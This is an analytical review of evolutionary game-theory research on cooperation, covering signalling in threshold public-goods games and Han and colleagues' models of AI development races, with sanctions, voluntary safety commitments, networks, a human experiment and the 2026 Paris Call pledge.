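More information about the past also lowered cooperation in an evolutionary model without agreements or fines. Martinez-Vaquero, Santos and Trianni (2020), in *Signalling boosts the evolution of cooperation in repeated group interactions*, studied groups of nine who play repeatedly in one of two environments. In the productive environment, contributions are multiplied by r = 10 and shared, but only if at least five players contribute. In the other, each contributor loses 1 unit of payoff and nobody gains. The first could represent a food shortage that calls for joint effort, and the second a time of plenty that doesn't.

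Players may send a signal in one environment, both or neither. They then contribute or not depending on whether the signals reach a quorum, here more than half the group. The signals have no fixed meaning, and come to mean "contribute" in some populations and "don't contribute" in others. Players may also remember whether at least five players contributed in the last round. With both signals and memory, there are 64 possible strategies.

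Without signals or memory, players almost always defect unless the productive environment is nearly certain. If enough others contribute, a player gets back 10/9 of their own contribution, but only in the productive environment. Contributing therefore benefits the player only if that environment has a probability above 0.9.

Memory alone, which allows reciprocity, raises cooperation somewhat, and signals alone raise it much more. With signals, the share of cooperative moves roughly follows the probability of the productive environment, so players contribute mostly when it is useful. This remains true when each signal reduces the payoff by 0.3.

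The comparison gives signals one advantage, because players can base their signals on the environment but cannot base their use of memory on it. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues therefore let players act directly on what they perceive. With perfect perception, even players without signals or memory cooperated almost as much as signallers. When players misread the environment 10% of the time, cooperation fell sharply without signals but stayed high with them. A quorum corrects individual errors. If nine players each have an independent 10% chance of misreading the environment, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than 0.1%.

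Signals work here without fines because r is larger than the group size. Once enough others contribute, a player gains slightly by contributing too, so the main problem is coordination. In the central-organiser model, a contribution returns only 0.6, so a player who had promised to contribute would still gain by defecting. Defection also takes over in the signalling model when r is low. The result doesn't show that signals could replace enforceable agreements.

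### Why memory makes signals less effective

Players with both signals and memory cooperate less than players with signals alone, but more than players with memory alone. When signals cost 0.3, they cooperate barely more than players with memory alone.

The cause is a type of player that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call opportunistic. These players use the signals to tell when contributions are needed, but they contribute only if the previous round failed and otherwise leave it to others.

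A simple example, ignoring errors and signalling costs, shows how opportunists benefit. A group in the productive environment has five steady contributors and four opportunists. The five contributors are enough for the group to succeed every round, so the opportunists never contribute. Everyone receives 10 × 5/9, or about 5.6 per round, but each contributor gives up 1 of that. If opportunists take over the whole population, all nine group members contribute after a failure and none after a success. The group then succeeds only every other round, and its members average 4.5 per round, compared with 9 each in a group of steady contributors.

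Raising the threshold makes opportunism less profitable. If the same group needed seven contributors, it would fail whenever the opportunists held back, so they would have to contribute every other round. Their advantage over the steady contributors would then drop from 1 to 0.5. In the full model, players who rely only on signals prevail across much of the range of conditions when the threshold is seven or more. Where the productive environment is common, players who always contribute but never signal can also prevail.

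The outcome also depends on what players remember. In one variant, they know how many others contributed, so they can tell whether the group would have succeeded without them. Opportunists then almost disappear, but what replaces them depends on how many other contributors players count as enough when remembering. Signallers take over if that number is below the threshold for success; otherwise, the population mostly ends up defecting.

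## AI development races: the models his co-authors built

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts built their models of AI races without Martinez-Vaquero, and they cite him only in passing. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduces the basic model and has none of his papers in its main reference list. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the race on networks and has none in its main list either. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) cites his 2015 paper on apology and a 2017 paper on guilt as ideas for incentives that later models could include. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) cites the paper on central organisers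 as a guide for extending agreements beyond two developers. The race models use the same copying rule, rare mutations and risk-dominance test as the earlier commitment models.

### Safe and unsafe developers

In the basic model, two developers race through W steps towards a prize B. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions at a cost c, or skips them and moves s times as fast. The two also share a smaller benefit b in every round, in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they finish together. A developer that never takes precautions has a disaster with probability p and loses everything it has earned. One that skips them half the time runs half that risk.

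The usual settings are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. In a short race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so b and c hardly matter. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round. Two safe developers earn B/(2W) each. Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they finish s times sooner, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W). Developers as a group therefore do better with safety if

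1 > (1 − p)s, or p > 1 − 1/s.

When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the unsafe one earns (1 − p)sB/W and the safe one gets none of the prize. Safety is risk-dominant only if

B/(2W) > (1 − p)[sB/(2W) + sB/W],

which reduces to p > 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them is a dilemma zone, where developers would all be better off safe but unsafe development takes over. The table shows one case from each zone, in units where each member of a safe pair earns 1. A safe developer who meets an unsafe one earns roughly 0 in all three.

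| Disaster risk | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival | Better for the group | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 | 1.35 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | safe | unsafe |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | safe | safe |

This is why Han and colleagues warn against regulating every race. At a risk of 10%, forcing all developers to act safely would cut the average payoff by about a quarter, from 1.35 to 1. At a risk of 90%, developers come to act safely without being forced.

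The warning depends on the model averaging payoffs per round, which makes a prize won in two thirds of the time count 1.5 times as much. If payoffs were counted per race, two unsafe developers would earn (1 − p)B/2 each, which is less than each member of a safe pair earns at any risk above zero, and the low-risk zone would disappear. Averaging per round makes sense if developers can go straight on to another race, but less so for a technology that can be won only once.

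The model also includes only the developers' payoffs, so it leaves out people outside the race, who might suffer most from a disaster. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a disaster also hurts the safe rival, but the thresholds for short races stayed the same because that rival had already lost the prize.

More competitors make the dilemma worse, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe developer who wins. With N developers, the lower threshold stays the same, but the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five developers, the upper threshold is 94%. Reciprocity doesn't help, because a developer who starts safe and then copies its rival falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up.

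In a very long race, the problem can reverse. Over a million rounds the prize adds only 0.01 per round, so the outcome depends on the benefit b and the cost c. Suppose an unsafe developer has a 50% chance in each round of being exposed and losing that round's benefit. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round and two unsafe ones earn 1.5(1 − p) each, so unsafe development is better for the group up to a risk p of 33%. Yet safe developers are risk-dominant at every level of risk, partly because they collect the whole benefit when an unsafe rival is exposed. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less. They find a similar problem when there is no monitoring, but only because their formula leaves out the risk of disaster for developers who copy an unsafe rival, even though these developers skip precautions in almost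 every round.

### Rewards and sanctions

In the paper on incentives, Han and colleagues let safe developers slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, or speed up a safe one. Either action also slows the developer that takes it. If a sanction stops both sides completely, safety becomes risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone of a short race. Weaker sanctions make it risk-dominant in only part of that zone.

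Strong sanctions that burden the sanctioner little also suppress unsafe development when the risk is low and unsafe development would benefit the group. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards avoid it, but in most of the dilemma zone they reduce unsafe development less than sanctions do. Developers who give rewards also stay rare, because safe developers who accept rewards without giving any do better. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unclear, and sanctions when a regulator can tell early that it is high.

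### Voluntary safety commitments

A regulator often can't tell early on, because the risks of a new technology may become clear only after people have adopted it. Han and colleagues therefore let developers decide for themselves whether to face sanctions. Before a short race, each developer can commit to safety, and the agreement holds only if both do. A developer who breaks it loses speed, but one who never committed can be as unsafe as it likes. The model has five strategies:

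| Developer | If both have committed | Otherwise | Sanctions a cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing committer | safe | unsafe | yes |
| Plain committer | safe | unsafe | no |
| Fake committer | unsafe | unsafe | no |
| Safe non-committer | – | safe | no |
| Unsafe non-committer | – | unsafe | no |

The honest committers' behaviour without an agreement matters most. They skip precautions too, so a developer who refuses to commit no longer gets an easy win. In the units of the earlier table, two honest committers earn 1 each, and every pairing that involves an unsafe non-committer gives both sides s(1 − p). Committers are then risk-dominant over unsafe non-committers if

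1 + s(1 − p) > 2s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

This is exactly the threshold above which safety is better for the group. Below it, unsafe non-committers win, and nobody penalises them because they broke no promise. So the pledge avoids over-regulation without anyone having to estimate the risk in advance.

Without sanctions, the 78% threshold returns when developers cheat, because a fake committer earns as much against a plain committer as an unsafe developer earns against a safe one in the basic model. Han and colleagues tested sanctions that lower the cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. If sanctioning slows the punisher from 1 to 0.7, the punisher wins the race. If it slows the punisher by 1, the punisher stops and the cheat still wins, though it needs almost 200 rounds instead of 67. In that case, cheats keep their advantage under the risk-dominance test up to a risk of about 62%.

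Even so, the option to commit reduces unsafe development in much of the dilemma zone, compared with sanctions alone. Fake committers and unsafe non-committers do equally well against each other, so the population can drift from fake committers to unsafe non-committers, whom committers can then replace. In the simulations, unsafe non-committers prevail at low risk, committers who punish prevail in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe non-committers prevail at higher risks. Costly sanctions leave some cheats in the population.

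Han and colleagues also modelled an institution that punished cheats in place of rivals doing so. It lowered a cheat's speed by 1 or by 0.5, and the results were similar to those with punishment by rivals. When the institution punished all unsafe developers, whether they had committed or not, over-regulation returned. The smaller penalty caused less over-regulation but was also less effective in the dilemma zone. With s = 1.5, a reduction of 0.5 exactly cancels the advantage of skipping precautions, but faster unsafe development requires a larger reduction. The model omits the cost of running the institution.

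The cost of arranging agreements matters much less here than in the donation game. The model has a cost of committing in every round, but the parameter settings listed with the results don't include its value. A safe pair earns about 51 each per round, so a cost of 1 would take only 2% of that. The free-riders that matter are plain committers, who leave the punishing to others. They earn as much as punishers as long as everyone keeps the agreement, so they can become common by chance, which makes it easier for cheats to spread.

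### Unequal networks

All these results come from models in which every developer is equally likely to race any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues put always-safe and always-unsafe developers on networks, where they race and copy only their neighbours. On a grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results barely changed. On networks where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, safe behaviour spread across much more of the dilemma zone in short races. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours also tended to be connected to each other.

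Hubs, the well-connected developers, matter because they add up their payoffs from many races, which makes others more likely to copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided payoffs by the number of connections, most of the improvement disappeared. The finding therefore applies only if well-connected developers gain from taking part in more races.

They also made some of the best-connected developers, or hubs, permanently safe. In short races, a few safe hubs considerably reduced unsafe development at a risk of 50%, but had less effect at 10%, where unsafe development is favoured in the model. In long races, making only the largest hub safe, out of 1,000 developers, was usually enough to make the whole population safe. This happened even when risk-taking would have been better for the group, so targeting hubs can also cause over-regulation.

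### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a short race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran a company that competed with one other company. A safe choice moved the company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose safe and 2 points if they both chose unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

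The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, for an average of nine rounds. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all their points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

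These levels allow a rough test of the basic model. Although the experiment counts points per race, safety would still become risk-dominant at a maximum risk of about 66% if players were only always-safe or always-unsafe, so unsafe choices should fall sharply between 60% and 90%.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Risk-dominant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | always unsafe |
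| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | always unsafe |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | always safe |

Unsafe choices did not fall. Fernández Domingos and Han had also predicted a difference between the 60% and 90% treatments when they preregistered the study. They had expected people's general willingness to take risks to matter, but it did not. Unsafe choices were more common in the 10% treatment, which they added later, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in that treatment, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment and 43% in the 90% treatment.

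Players may have responded weakly to risk partly because a little unsafe play was a good strategy in every treatment. Over nine rounds, a player who is unsafe only once beats a rival who is always safe. Even in the 90% treatment, being unsafe once carries only a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always being safe. Models with only always-safe and always-unsafe developers leave out this option.

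The title's finding that falling behind drives unsafe choices comes from exploratory analyses and is weaker than it sounds. When both players had just chosen safely, those further behind were more likely to switch to an unsafe choice, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The rival's last move was a better predictor: among players who had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafely. But both effects narrowly missed significance in the preregistered regression, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results do not establish cause and effect.

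They then built an evolutionary model with two added strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Under fairly strong selection, the copiers who start safe dominate at a maximum risk of 90%, and they never play unsafe against each other. The participants, however, played unsafe more than half the time. The model fits the data best with weak selection and frequent random changes of strategy, so the fit is little evidence of why people behaved as they did. The experiment also had no pledges or sanctions, so it did not test the commitment model.

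### What a pledge would need

In the commitment model, regulators don't need to know the risk, but developers still have to learn about it. They do so by copying whoever earns more, and the payoffs they compare already include the average loss from disasters. Developers could learn this way about setbacks that happen often, but not about a catastrophe that happens once and leaves no successful developers to copy.

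If a disaster would also harm the public, society should prefer safe development at a lower risk of disaster than developers do. With s = 1.5, a voluntary pledge would still leave developers acting unsafely at risks of up to 33%, because it reflects their payoffs and not the public's. Mandatory rules that count as over-regulation in the model could then be justified.

The model also assumes that a rival or institution notices every breach right away and never accuses an honest developer. Real developers do much of their work in private. They also make mistakes, and this model has no equivalent of the costly apology to deal with them. Han and colleagues argue that legal contracts can secure compliance, but a court case may take longer than a short race, and the penalty in the model works only because it slows the cheat down before the finish.

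A recent pledge shows that practice is far from these conditions. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The safety group in the headline is the French group CeSIA.

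Without common limits, it is hard to tell when a signatory has broken its promise, let alone penalise it. In the model, a pledge without penalties does not stop cheats anywhere in the dilemma zone. The alerts could still help by giving developers better information about the risk, an effect the model leaves out. Another problem is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. In the model, developers who commit put pressure on outsiders by skipping precautions whenever they race against them, so both sides race unsafely until the outsiders join.
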